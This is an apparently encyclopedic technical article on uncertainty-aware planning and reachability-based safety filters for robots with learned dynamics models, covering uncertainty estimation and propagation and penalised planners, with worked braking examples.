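# Uncertainty-aware planning and reachability shields with learned dynamics models

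## Planning and stopping with a learned model

Uncertainty-aware planning and reachability-based shielding are methods for keeping a robot or software agent out of danger by predicting the results of its actions. Both use a model of the machine's surroundings fitted to data. A planner uses the model to predict where a sequence of actions leads, and rejects sequences that end in harm or pass through conditions the model predicts badly. A shield sits between the controller and the motors and blocks an action unless a safe sequence of actions can follow it. The methods came from control engineering and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. Most of the evidence comes from simulated control tasks and robot arms.

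### Learned models and their uncertainty

A dynamics model is a function that takes a system's current state and an action and returns the next state. For a car, the state might be its position and speed, and the action the force on the brake pedal. Engineers can often derive this function from physics. When they can't, or when the physics omits something important such as tyre slip, they fit all or part of the function to recorded data. The result is a learned dynamics model. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write the general form as f̂(x, u) = f̂ₙ(x, u) + f̂ₗ(x, u), where x is the state, u is the action, f̂ₙ represents prior knowledge and f̂ₗ is the correction learned from data. If there is no prior knowledge, f̂ₙ is zero.

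A robot that works from camera images cannot measure its state directly. It can instead use a world model, which compresses each image into a short list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts how those numbers change with the robot's actions. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) note in *World Models* that reinforcement learning researchers often use the term to mean only a learned transition function with a reward predictor, while others apply it to general-purpose simulators. The narrower sense is enough for planning and stopping.

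A learned model's predictions can be uncertain in two ways. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the system itself, such as wind gusts pushing a drone, and more data does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data or knowledge. For example, a model trained only on dry roads has no basis for predicting how a car brakes on a wet one, but training on recordings of wet braking would provide that basis.

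The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model, as *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) points out. If the model has no input for road wetness, variation in braking distance looks like noise, but a richer model that includes wetness can explain part of it. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) separates epistemic uncertainty that shrinks with more samples of the same kind from epistemic uncertainty that shrinks only with data from somewhere else. For example, if a model has been trained only on dry roads, another thousand kilometres of dry-road data would not reduce its uncertainty about wet ones.

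Epistemic uncertainty is the more useful warning sign because it marks where the model may be wrong. A common estimate is ensemble disagreement, the spread among the predictions of several separately trained models. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, rely on the model only for state-action pairs whose epistemic uncertainty is below a threshold. These pairs form the certain set. Without a restriction like this, a planner or learning agent tends towards model exploitation, choosing a plan because the model's errors make it look good.

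### The planning loop

Most planners in this field use model-predictive control (MPC). At each time step, the controller measures the current state and uses the model to search for a sequence of N actions that minimises a cost J. It executes only the first action, then measures and plans again. The search usually has constraints. Every predicted state must lie in an allowed set S, every action in an allowed set A, and the last predicted state in a terminal set T, where a known controller can hold the system for as long as necessary after the plan ends.

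Replanning from a fresh measurement keeps prediction errors from accumulating over the whole task, though they still accumulate within each plan. *DexLatentWorld* (2026) replans this way on robot hands and grippers, using a learned model of how a scene moves. The planner samples many candidate action sequences, scores the motion the model predicts for each, and concentrates the next round of samples around the best ones. After a few rounds, it executes the first part of the best sequence and then replans.

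### Failure sets, safe sets and reachable sets

The failure set contains the states that the system must never enter, such as those in which a car overlaps a wall. As Schoellig and colleagues stress, some states outside this set still leave no way to avoid entering it later. For example, a car that can brake at 5 m/s² on a dry road needs v²/2a = 100/10 = 10 m to stop from 10 m/s. If it is driving towards a wall 8 m away, it has not hit anything yet, but a crash is already unavoidable.

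The safe set contains the states from which some policy (a rule for choosing actions) can avoid the failure set for the whole period considered. In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) formally define a set as safe if it lies entirely within the allowed states and if, from every state in it, some control signal keeps the system inside it. They also describe a safety value function, which assigns to each state the smallest safety margin the system will ever reach under the best possible safety policy. For the car on the dry road, this value is d − v²/10, where d is the distance to the wall in metres and v is the speed in m/s. At 8 m and 10 m/s, it is −2. A negative value means that the system cannot avoid failure, and the largest safe set consists of exactly the states with a value of zero or more.

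Computing these sets means reasoning about everything that could happen, either forward or backward in time. The forward reachable set contains all states the system could be in after given actions, under any allowed disturbance or model error. Suppose the engineer knows only that the brakes slow the car by between 4 and 5 m/s². From 10 m/s, the car will have travelled between 7.5 and 8 m after one second of braking and between 10 and 12 m after two, so the range of possible positions grows from half a metre to two metres. If this range has not reached the wall by the time the car stops, the braking plan is safe.

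The backward calculation starts from the failure set and finds the states that lead into it. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) uses two aircraft as an example. The failure set contains the states in which the aircraft are closer than the five miles of horizontal separation that US regulators require, and the backward reachable set contains the states from which the second aircraft can force that outcome whatever the first one does. A backward reachable *set* covers only failure at the end of the time period, so safety work needs the backward reachable *tube*, which covers failure at any time within the period. *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) defines the tube as the states from which the system will inevitably enter the failure set under some worst-case disturbance, whatever control it applies. The safe set is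 every state outside the tube.

### Safety filters

A safety filter uses these sets while the machine is running to check each action the main controller proposes, and it replaces any action that could lead out of the safe set. Wang and colleagues describe a filter as having three parts: a monitor that checks the proposed action, a fallback policy that can keep the system in the safe set, and an intervention scheme that determines how the fallback policy overrides the proposed action. The filter guarantees safety only if the system starts inside a set where the fallback policy can keep it, and the filter rejects every action that fails the monitor's check.

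Safety filters intervene in different ways. Some leave the main controller alone until the system reaches the edge of the safe set, then hand over completely to the fallback policy. This restricts the controller least, but it can produce jerky motion when the controller keeps driving back towards the edge. Others solve a small optimisation problem at every step to find the action closest to the proposed one that meets the safety condition. A shield is a safety filter that allows or blocks actions, usually those of a reinforcement learning agent. Besides correct mathematics, all of these filters need up-to-date state estimates with justified error bounds, a corrective action that the machine can physically carry out, and a fallback for when the optimisation fails, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out.

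### The shared pipeline

Planners, filters and shields differ in what they compute, but nearly all of them run through the same steps:

1. Predict the states that the proposed actions lead to.
2. Estimate how uncertain the model is about each step of the prediction.
3. Carry that uncertainty forward, since each predicted state is the starting point for the next and hands on its error.
4. Compare the result with a limit, such as the edge of the failure set or a threshold on uncertainty.
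5. Let the action through, replace it, or stop.

Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, compress most of this into one condition. Write Rₙ for the reachable set n steps ahead, vₙ for the action at that step and C for the certain set. Their filter accepts a plan only if

Rₙ × vₙ ⊆ (S × A) ∩ C for n = 1, …, N − 1, and R_N ⊆ T.

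Every state the system could be in, paired with the action it would take there, must be allowed and must also lie in C, the region where the model is accurate enough to rely on. The plan must then end somewhere the system can stay safe. An ordinary predictive filter does not require the pairs to lie in C. Because of this requirement, a plan can fail the test far from any known hazard if it leaves the region that the data cover.

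Schoellig and colleagues give a small simulated example of the same steps. A car must reach a target over bumpy ground without exceeding a speed of 0.6, and the measurements of the ground have a gap in the middle. The model is a Gaussian process, a regression method that returns a standard deviation σ with each prediction. The planner carries σ forward along the plan and requires that predicted speed plus βσ stay below 0.6. With β = 0, which ignores the uncertainty, the car breaks the limit. Raising β to 2 reduces the violations, but the car performs worse on the task. Adding measurements from inside the gap recovers some of the lost performance at the same β, with no violations.

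### Reactive and anticipatory triggers

A trigger is the rule for when the machine stops or hands over control. A reactive trigger uses only the present state or errors already observed, while an anticipatory trigger uses predicted future states.

The car from the earlier example is travelling at 10 m/s and needs 10 m to stop on dry road. A wet patch covers the last 12 m before the wall. The training data contain no wet road, and the car's true deceleration on the patch is 2.5 m/s², half the dry figure.

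A reactive trigger could fire when the car enters the patch, perhaps because the wheels begin to slip. Even if it detects the patch perfectly and the car brakes at once, stopping on the wet surface takes 100/5 = 20 m. Only 12 m are left, so the car hits the wall at about 6.3 m/s.

Looking ahead does not help by itself. A planner that uses its dry-road model everywhere would calculate a stopping distance of 10 m and start braking 10 m from the wall, when the car is already on the wet surface. The car would hit the wall at about 7.1 m/s, faster than the car with the reactive trigger.

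Now suppose the trigger treats the patch as forbidden because the model is uncertain there. The car must stop before the patch, which begins 12 m from the wall, so it does all its braking on dry road, where the model is accurate. It needs 10 m to stop, so the trigger must fire 10 + 12 = 22 m from the wall. If the system checks only ten times a second, the car travels a metre between checks, and 23 m would be safer. Under this rule, the car cannot cross the patch at all, even at walking pace. An engineer who could bound how slippery the patch is could let the car brake later.

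In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) apply the same idea to a robot arm that works from camera images. They add every predicted transition whose epistemic uncertainty exceeds a threshold to the failure set, then compute a fallback policy that avoids the enlarged set. They argue that methods that only detect unfamiliar situations don't give the robot a way to respond to them.

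A collision alarm is useful only if it comes early enough to act on, and small delays matter. *Dual Stress* (Chahine, Abanes et al., 2026) tested alarm timing on a small simulated car in crossing traffic. For each collision, the study calculated the last moment at which braking alone could still prevent the crash, and counted an alarm as timely only if it came at least 0.1 s before that deadline. Of 2,000 test scenarios, 309 ended in a collision that braking could have prevented. In 78 of those, neither of the two warning systems tested gave a timely alarm. All 78 eventually triggered an alarm, and the best alarm came a median of 0.05 s after the deadline. The study used a fixed physical model of the car, but the deadline would also apply with a learned model.

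Outside the laboratory, the distinction can be harder to see because a reactive system sometimes succeeds. *SENSE-VAD* (2026) describes a video of a commercial self-driving car that successfully swerves around a scooter rider as the rider falls into the road. But the rider had already been wobbling towards the kerb, and an attentive driver might have slowed down earlier. Some recent robot monitors try to act on this kind of early evidence. *ReAP* (2026) and several systems it is compared with assess the predicted consequences of an action before the robot takes it. One of them, ContactGuard, starts its check when a gripper is about to close and evaluates the predicted state after contact.

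The anticipatory trigger in the braking example needs a prediction of the car's position that reaches far enough ahead, and an uncertainty estimate that is high on the patch before the car gets there. Braking from 10 m/s takes two seconds. A planner that looks only one second ahead, with no terminal set, would judge the car safe at 20 m from the wall, because after one second of braking it is still half a metre short of the patch. But the car is still moving at 5 m/s at that point and will slide onto the patch. If the model makes the same confident prediction for wet asphalt as for dry, the patch never becomes forbidden and the car crashes at 7.1 m/s.

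Control researchers worked on this second requirement long before neural-network world models. Dual control theory included a "cautionary" term, which makes a controller account for its model's uncertainty. *Exploiting Model Uncertainty Estimates for Safe Dynamic Control Learning* (Schneider, 1996) combined that term with a learned model on a simulated cart that had to reach a target quickly without dropping the pole balanced on it. A planner that treated the model as correct dropped the pole when the cart started far from the target, because the path it predicted to be best went far outside the 50 data points used to build the model. The cautious version averaged over the possible next states, with a penalty of a million for failure. It started from the same 50 points and never dropped the pole, and its control cost fell from 12,393 to 6,270 over three trials as new data let it move faster.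 Schneider argued that estimating a model's uncertainty well where it has no data matters at least as much as making it accurate where data are plentiful.

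## Estimating model uncertainty and carrying it forward in time

An anticipatory trigger depends on how far off the model's predictions could be both one step and fifty steps ahead. Gaussian processes and ensembles of neural networks both estimate one-step uncertainty. Extending that estimate to fifty steps is harder, and common methods can give very different results for the same model.

### One-step estimates

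A Gaussian process predicts the outcome at a new input from the outcomes at similar inputs in its data. Write z for a state-action pair, Z for the pairs in the data and Y for the outcomes there. A function called the kernel, k(z, z′), sets how closely the outcomes at two inputs should vary together. The usual choice is λ·exp(−‖z − z′‖²/2η), which falls towards zero as the inputs move apart. Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control*, give the prediction at z as a Gaussian distribution with mean and variance

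μ(z) = k(z, Z) [k(Z, Z) + σ_w² I]⁻¹ Y

σ²(z) = k(z, z) − k(z, Z) [k(Z, Z) + σ_w² I]⁻¹ k(Z, z),

where σ_w² is the variance of the measurement noise and I is the identity matrix. The variance starts from k(z, z), its value with no data at all, and the second term subtracts what the data reveal about z. What remains is epistemic uncertainty.

With a single measurement, λ = η = 1 and σ_w² = 0.01, the standard deviation σ is 0.10 at the measured input, 0.80 one unit away and 1.00 three units away, where the measurement has almost no effect. The mean falls back to zero over the same distance, so if the Gaussian process learns only a correction to a physics model, the prediction returns to that of the physics model far from the data.

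The outcomes Y do not appear in the variance formula and affect σ only through λ, η and σ_w², which engineers usually choose by searching for the values that make the data most probable. Scampicchio and colleagues warn that this search can settle on a poor solution. The choice matters because with η = 100 in the example above, σ three units away would be 0.31 instead of 1.00. Some theorems bound the true error everywhere by βσ(z) with high probability, but β depends on properties of the unknown function, so people tend to pick it by rule of thumb.

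Exact fitting also takes time proportional to the cube of the number of data points. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, add that common kernels suit smooth motion but poorly model the sudden changes that occur when a robot touches something. They instead used neural networks that each output a mean μ and a variance σ² for the next state. In one dimension, training minimises (y − μ)²/σ² + log σ², where y is the observed outcome. The first term penalises errors that are large compared with the predicted variance. The logarithm stops the network from predicting a huge variance everywhere.

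One such network can represent noise but not its own lack of data. Chua and colleagues therefore trained five, each on a different random resample of the same dataset. Where data are plentiful, the networks have to agree. Elsewhere nothing forces them to. For B networks with means μ_b and variances σ_b², the variance of the combined prediction is

Var[y] = (1/B) Σ σ_b² + (1/B) Σ (μ_b − μ̄)²,

where μ̄ is the average of the means. The average predicted variance estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the spread of the means, the ensemble disagreement, estimates epistemic uncertainty. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017) derives the same split for Bayesian neural networks from the law of total variance.

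Suppose the car from the braking example is travelling at 10 m/s and its model also takes road wetness as an input. Five networks predict the car's speed after 0.1 s of full braking, each with a noise variance of 0.0025. On dry road their means are 9.49, 9.50, 9.50, 9.50 and 9.51 m/s. The variance of these means, which measures the networks' disagreement, is 0.00004, so almost all the uncertainty is noise. On wet road, which is missing from the training data, the means are 9.5, 9.6, 9.7, 9.8 and 9.9 m/s. The disagreement rises to 0.02, eight times the noise variance, and the total standard deviation is 0.15 m/s.

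The two terms only approximate the kinds of uncertainty they are named after. *Fully Heteroscedastic Count Regression with Deep Double Poisson Networks* (2024) describes the first as a proxy for aleatoric uncertainty. Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, point out that most experiments in this field use deterministic simulators. A network that still predicts a variance there is partly compensating for its limited capacity. Chua and colleagues warn that the predicted variance takes arbitrary values on inputs unlike the training data, which can disrupt planning. Disagreement can also fail as an estimate, because networks trained on the same data can all be wrong in the same way.

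### Following particles

PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), a planner by Chua and colleagues, became a starting point for much later work. It makes 20 copies of the current state, called particles, and moves each one forward by sampling a next state from the distribution that one network in the ensemble predicts. It then scores an action sequence by the particles' average reward.

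PETS has two versions, TS1 and TS∞. In TS1, a particle redraws its network at every step of a rollout (a simulated run of the model), while in TS∞ it keeps the same network throughout. TS∞ lets the planner separate the two kinds of uncertainty many steps ahead. The spread among particles that share a network is aleatoric, and the spread between the networks' averages is epistemic.

On four simulated tasks, PETS matched the final performance of PPO, a standard algorithm that learns without a model, in fewer than 100 trials. The type of model mattered more than the method of propagating uncertainty, and more advanced propagation methods brought only minor gains. But these results measure reward, and a planner can earn a good average reward even if it estimates its worst outcomes poorly.

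Whether a simulation draws an unknown quantity once or redraws it at every step makes a large difference for safety. *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (Hewing, Arcari and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with the system x(n+1) = 0.95·x(n) + θ + noise, where θ is an unknown offset. If θ is a fixed property of the system, it eventually shifts the state by 20θ. If the simulation redraws θ at every step, positive and negative draws largely cancel, and the resulting spread is only about 3.2 times the standard deviation of θ. Most unknowns are fixed. Weak brakes, for example, stay weak for the entire stop, but a rollout that redraws their strength every tenth of a second averages weak draws with strong ones and almost never produces the longest stopping distance. Hewing and colleagues found that many established prediction methods for Gaussian processes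 treat the draws at each step as independent and so underestimate the uncertainty, in some cases badly.

Keeping one network per particle avoids the cancellation but doesn't help with outcomes that no particle reaches. If an outcome has a 1% chance, 20 independent particles all miss it 82% of the time. In *Particle MPC for Uncertain and Learning-Based Control*, Dyro, Harrison and colleagues (2021) require every particle to satisfy the safety constraints, and they state that this protects the real system only if one of the particles matches it.

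### Keeping only a mean and a variance

A cheaper method describes the state at each step by a Gaussian. As *A Tutorial on Gaussian Process Learning-based Model Predictive Control* (2024) explains, a Gaussian process gives a Gaussian prediction when the input is known exactly, but generally not when the input is itself uncertain. Most controllers approximate the result as Gaussian again and carry on. In one dimension, with mean m(n) and variance v(n), the simplest rule is

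m(n+1) = μ(m(n)), v(n+1) = μ′(m(n))²·v(n) + σ²(m(n)).

The slope μ′ scales the existing uncertainty, and σ² adds the uncertainty of the new step. This needs one model evaluation per step instead of one per particle. For the kernel given earlier, another method, called moment matching, uses exact formulas for the mean and variance after each step.

A single Gaussian cannot represent two separate groups of outcomes. Suppose the car may or may not have reached the wet patch when it starts to brake. Its possible stopping points form two clusters, and the Gaussian is centred in the gap between them, where the car is unlikely to stop. Scampicchio and colleagues show a similar case in which the simple rule also exaggerates the variance, and note that it can understate the variance in other cases. In the PETS experiments, moment matching was competitive on low-dimensional tasks but unreliable on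 half-cheetah, a simulated running robot.

The basic rule also treats the model's errors at successive steps as independent. Hewing and colleagues correct for this by keeping the correlations between all the steps, which makes computation grow with the square of the horizon rather than in proportion to it. Their correction was almost perfect for the fixed unknown offset but made significant errors when the unknown quantity multiplied the state.

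Particles require so much computation with some newer models that Gaussians become practical again. A diffusion model generates a trajectory by removing noise over many small steps, so drawing hundreds of trajectories can take too long for a moving robot. Xue, Kam and colleagues (2026), in *Control-Ready Uncertainty for Trajectory Diffusion*, add a small network that predicts a Gaussian tube around each of several distinct futures, which also handles separate clusters. In four pedestrian-forecasting tests, the tubes fitted people's actual movements better on average than 256 sampled trajectories, and the method also ran on a real robot arm. However, the tubes cover only aleatoric uncertainty. A wide tube means that a pedestrian could plausibly move in many ways, not that the model lacks data about similar pedestrians.

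### Sets that contain every outcome

Robust planners use forward reachable sets, which provide more than a likely range. The sequence of these sets along a plan is called a tube.

Two constants determine its width in the simplest case. Let b be the largest error that the model and outside disturbances together can cause in one step, and let L be the most by which one step of the dynamics can multiply the distance between two states. If w(n) is the distance from the centre of the tube to its edge after n steps, then

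w(n+1) = L·w(n) + b.

*Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) uses this recursion in its safety proof. Starting from w(0) = 0, it gives w(n) = b(Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1). With b = 0.01 and L = 1.1, the width is about 0.16 after 10 steps and 11.6 after 50. The one-step error stays the same, but the dynamics multiply earlier errors at every step. In a corridor with walls one unit away on either side of the robot, the tube touches the walls by step 26. The planner then cannot prove any plan of 26 or more steps safe, even if the robot only has to stay in the middle.

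This pessimism comes partly from planning a fixed list of actions, whereas a real robot that drifts left will steer back to the right. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (2018) identifies this missing feedback as the reason such tubes grow unreasonably large, and adds a feedback controller to the prediction.

Suppose the true system is x(n+1) = 1.1·x(n) + u(n) + d(n), where the error d(n) is at most b = 0.01 in size. The planner chooses a nominal path z(n+1) = 1.1·z(n) + v(n), and the robot applies u = v − 0.2(x − z), which pushes it back towards that path. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives e(n+1) = 0.9·e(n) + d(n) for the gap e = x − z. Feedback reduces L, the factor multiplying the gap at each step, from 1.1 to 0.9, so the tube's radius levels off at b/(1 − L) = 0.1, however long the plan.

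The planner must keep the nominal path at least 0.1 from each wall and reserve 0.02 of the available action (0.2 × 0.1) for corrections. These margins let it make long plans and prove that they are safe.

Some planners leave the feedback controller out of their predictions. Dyro and colleagues found that the controller was hard to compute in real time and brought little improvement, because a planner that replans at every step already corrects its course. That is a fair point about performance, but it doesn't help prove safety, because a planner that ignores future corrections may reject a safe plan. Instead of including the controller, Dyro and colleagues adjust for how many future steps all particles must share the same actions. Sharing actions over the whole plan is too cautious, because the robot will learn along the way which particle is closest to the truth, while sharing only the first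 action is too optimistic, because it assumes that the robot will learn this immediately.

Tubes have other drawbacks. They don't distinguish likely states from unlikely ones, so an outcome that almost never happens restricts the plan as much as a common one. Their width is also very sensitive to L, which is hard to measure for a learned model. With L = 1.2 instead of 1.1, the width after 50 steps without feedback would be 455. Finally, the recursion allows for the largest model error in the most harmful direction at every step, even though the real error is fixed for a given state and action.

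Prajapat and colleagues reduce this last source of pessimism by combining particles with tubes. They draw many complete dynamics functions from a Gaussian process, simulate each one, and put a small tube around every path. Their theorem gives the number of draws needed for at least one function to lie within a chosen distance of the true dynamics. For example, if a single draw has a 1% chance of being that close, 368 draws are enough for a total failure probability of 5%. Only the small remaining error then goes through the recursion. But the number of draws grows very quickly as the required distance shrinks, and the method has so far been demonstrated on a simulated car and a pendulum. UPSi, the predictive safety filter introduced earlier, instead builds ellipsoidal tubes from a neural network ensemble.

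### Stopping a rollout when model error builds up

An agent that trains on simulated experience needs rollouts that resemble the real environment. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025), in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that TS1 rollouts are too random for this purpose. They vary more than the real environment because TS1 adds the networks' disagreement to the real noise. They still vary too little to represent uncertainty about the true dynamics, because the disagreements partly cancel from step to step. This is consistent with the finding that redrawing the model's errors underestimates uncertainty.

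Their method, Infoprop, removes the disagreement from the simulated states and keeps a separate account of it. At each step, it

1. combines the networks' predictions into one estimate of the environment's distribution, with mean μ̄ and variance Σ̄;
2. measures the spread of the networks' means around μ̄, written Σ^Δ;
3. draws a sample ŝ from a randomly chosen network;
4. moves the sample towards the mean, to μ̄ + K(ŝ − μ̄), where K = Σ̄/(Σ̄ + Σ^Δ), and draws the next state around that point with variance (1 − K)Σ̄.

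Averaged over many samples, the next state has mean μ̄ and variance Σ̄, so its spread reflects only the estimated randomness of the environment. The variance in step 4 measures how much information the model's error has obscured. In the braking example, K is 0.98 on dry road, and the remaining standard deviation is 0.006 m/s. On wet road, K is 0.11, a sample of 9.9 m/s moves to 9.72 m/s, and the remaining standard deviation is 0.047 m/s. Infoprop converts this uncertainty into entropy, measured in bits, and the wet step loses about 2.9 bits more than the dry one.

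A rollout stops when the entropy of any one step exceeds a limit, or when the sum over all its steps exceeds a second limit. The single-step limit catches a sudden move into unfamiliar states, and the limit on the sum catches small errors that add up over many familiar ones. In the experiments, the single-step limit was the 99th percentile of the entropies in the agent's recorded data. The limit on the sum was 100 times the first percentile, which allows about a hundred very accurate steps or far fewer mediocre ones.

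On a simulated one-legged hopper, Infoprop rollouts ran for up to 100 steps and stayed close to the real distribution, whereas two earlier methods stopped at 10 or 11 steps. Agents trained with Infoprop matched or beat the best earlier method on several tasks. Learning was unstable on the simulated humanoid, which the researchers attribute mainly to how the agent learned from the data.

In *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, Frauenknecht and colleagues build on this to argue more broadly for restricting the region where an agent uses its model, instead of keeping rollouts short. The amount by which a model can overstate the agent's reward depends on the length of the rollouts and on the model's worst error in that region. Short rollouts are the usual remedy, but they make the agent short-sighted. Under the restriction, rollouts can run for as long as they stay inside the certain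 set and under the limit on accumulated error. The evidence includes a small unicycle robot that, trained with Infoprop, learned to race substantially better than a model-predictive controller after 11 minutes of real driving.

The argument assumes that, inside the certain set, the networks are right on average and do not underestimate the noise. A safety engineer should check both assumptions. Because Infoprop removes epistemic uncertainty from the predicted states, their spread is too narrow to serve as a reachable set, and only the stopping rule protects against model error.

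### Setting a threshold from held-out data

Infoprop sets its limits using the same data that trained the networks, and nothing guarantees that new data will stay below them as often as the training data did. Conformal prediction can set such limits with a guarantee. Scampicchio and colleagues list it as an alternative to a Gaussian process's own error bounds, and note that it is fast and assumes no particular distribution.

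The basic method scores n transitions held out from training, for example by dividing each prediction error by the predicted standard deviation σ. It then sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold q, where α is the chosen acceptable miss rate. A new score will be no larger than q with probability at least 1 − α.

Suppose there are 19 held-out braking measurements and α is 0.1. The position is 20 × 0.9 = 18, and the 18th smallest score, q, is 2.4. If the model now predicts a speed of 9.50 m/s with σ = 0.05, the interval is 9.50 ± 0.12. The 90% guarantee assumes that the new measurement comes from the same conditions as the other 19. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, and in 18 of them it is no larger than q. An accurate Gaussian σ would need a multiplier of only about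 1.64 for 90% coverage, so a q of 2.4 suggests that the model is overconfident. For α = 0.01, the position would be 20, but there are only 19 scores. That level requires at least 99 measurements.

The same procedure works with ensemble disagreement as the score, and q then becomes the threshold for a trigger. Familiar transitions will set off the trigger at most 10% of the time, which limits false alarms but not the number of bad predictions that go undetected.

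The guarantee holds only if the new data resemble the held-out data. Measurements from dry roads don't give a reliable estimate of the miss rate on wet ones. Even on dry roads, the 90% is an average, and coverage could be higher on straights and lower in bends. The 90% also applies to one transition at a time, so the chance that all 50 steps of a plan stay within their limits can be much lower. For this reason, Seo and colleagues calibrate their latent safety filter on whole trajectories. Model exploitation can also undermine the guarantee, because the transitions that a planner picks may be quite unlike those in the held-out set.

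## Planners that penalise uncertainty along a trajectory

The simplest way to use an uncertainty estimate is to lower a plan's score for passing through states where the model's predictions are uncertain. The planner can then choose a more predictable route with less reward. The engineer has to choose a coefficient, λ, that sets how much reward the planner will trade for predictability.

### Sampling-based planning

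Most planners for neural network models try out many action sequences inside the model and gradually narrow the search. In the cross-entropy method (CEM), the planner keeps a mean and a standard deviation for every action in the plan. *Progress-JEPA* (2026) gives the procedure for a latent world model:

1. Draw N action sequences from the current means and standard deviations.
2. Roll each sequence through the model.
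3. Score the predicted states.
4. Keep the K best sequences, called the elites.
5. Replace the means and standard deviations with those of the elites, and return to step 1.

Suppose the plan is a single brake setting between 0 and 1, and the planner tries 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. If 0.6 and 0.8 score best, the new mean is 0.7 and the new standard deviation is 0.1, so most of the next samples fall between 0.6 and 0.8. Real planners do this on a larger scale. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) uses a standard setting of 30 rounds, each with 300 sequences, of which the 30 best are kept as elites, so one plan takes 9,000 simulated runs.

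Model-predictive path integral control (MPPI) uses every sample instead of only the elites. As *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes it, the planner adds random noise to its current action sequence many times, then updates the sequence with an average that gives low-cost samples exponentially more weight. A sample with cost J gets a weight proportional to exp(−J/τ), where τ is the temperature. With τ = 1, samples that cost 1, 2 and 5 get weights of 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. Averaging can fail when two different routes are both good. For example, if one route passes a tree on the left and another passes it on the right, their average can run into the tree. *ELVIS* (2026) therefore updates several Gaussians in parallel.

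CEM and MPPI only compare scores and don't need derivatives, so an engineer can add almost any term to the score, including one that jumps at a threshold.

### Adding the penalty

Write R for the predicted reward summed over a plan, and U = σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σ_N for the uncertainty summed over its N steps. The penalised score is

score = R − λU.

In the braking example, the five networks' predictions for wet road had a standard deviation of 0.14 m/s per step, compared with 0.006 m/s for dry road. If those figures held at every step, a plan with ten steps on the wet patch would have a U of 1.4, and one with ten steps on dry road would have a U of 0.06.

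PETS, the particle-based planner described earlier, scores a plan by its particles' average reward, which does not itself penalise uncertainty. *Acting upon Imagination* (Remonda, Veas and Luzhnica, 2021) uses the same rule. A plan in which every particle receives a reward of 8 scores the same as one in which half receive 16 and half receive nothing. Subtracting the standard deviation would give the second plan a lower score, since its standard deviation is 8 and the first plan's is 0. Averaging can still produce caution if failure has a very large negative reward, as in Schneider's cart experiment, but only when at least one particle reaches the failure.

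In *Mind the Uncertainty*, Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues (2023) compared PETS with RAZER, a planner that adds three terms to the average cost. The first penalises the aleatoric uncertainty that the networks predict. The second is a bonus for ensemble disagreement, which draws the robot towards unfamiliar states while it collects training data. The third is a probabilistic constraint cost. RAZER fits a Gaussian to the particles at each step, calculates the probability that the system is in a forbidden region, and adds a fixed cost if that probability exceeds a limit δ. For example, if a robot's predicted position is 1 m short of a large forbidden region with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, the probability of being inside is 2.3%, so the step incurs the full cost if δ is 1% but none if δ is 5%.

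The clearest test is a simulated maze with three bridges over lava. The shortest bridge has random gusts of wind, while a longer route has protective walls. PETS and RAZER used the same learned model, trained on data from all parts of the maze. PETS sometimes tried the windy bridge because its few particles happened to miss the strong gusts, and it reached the goal in 58% of runs. RAZER reached the goal in up to 96% of runs, but it moved too slowly when the penalty weight was very high.

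In another test, a simulated robot arm had to move a box while noise disturbed its gripper. RAZER slid the box along the table and lifted it only where there was no noise, which kept the dropping rate below 20% even with considerable noise. But this planner used noisy copies of the true simulator, so it had no model error. In both tests the improvement came from penalising noise. The tests show that a penalty can make a planner avoid known randomness, but not whether it keeps a robot away from states missing from its data.

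### Soft and hard costs on rough ground

Kim, Mun and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Active Exploration and Uncertainty-Aware Deployment Using Probabilistic Ensemble Neural Network Dynamics*, also reverse the sign of the uncertainty term between training and deployment. During training, a simulated off-road vehicle sought manoeuvres on which the predictions of five networks disagreed. When it sought total uncertainty instead, which includes noise, its driving got worse after about 100 rounds of data collection, probably because it kept recording ordinary driving. In deployment, the planner penalises both disagreement and noise, since unpredictable motion can damage the vehicle whatever the cause.

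The deployment cost has two parts. The soft cost is 1,000 times the uncertainty at each step. The hard cost adds 10,000, the same as the cost of leaving the track, at any step where the uncertainty exceeds a threshold. Kim and colleagues compared four MPPI planners, each with a 3.5-second planning horizon, on a simulated course with large bumps and rough ground.

| Planner | Soft weight | Hard cost | Highest roll rate (rad/s) | Behaviour |
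|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0 | None | 2.46 | Drove over large bumps and overturned |
| Soft only | 1,000 | None | 2.06 | Avoided some bumps but not the largest |
| Soft and hard | 1,000 | 10,000 above 0.15 | 1.56 | Slowed down and drove around the largest bump |
| Hard only | 0 | 10,000 above 0.02 | 1.60 | Took the gentlest route |

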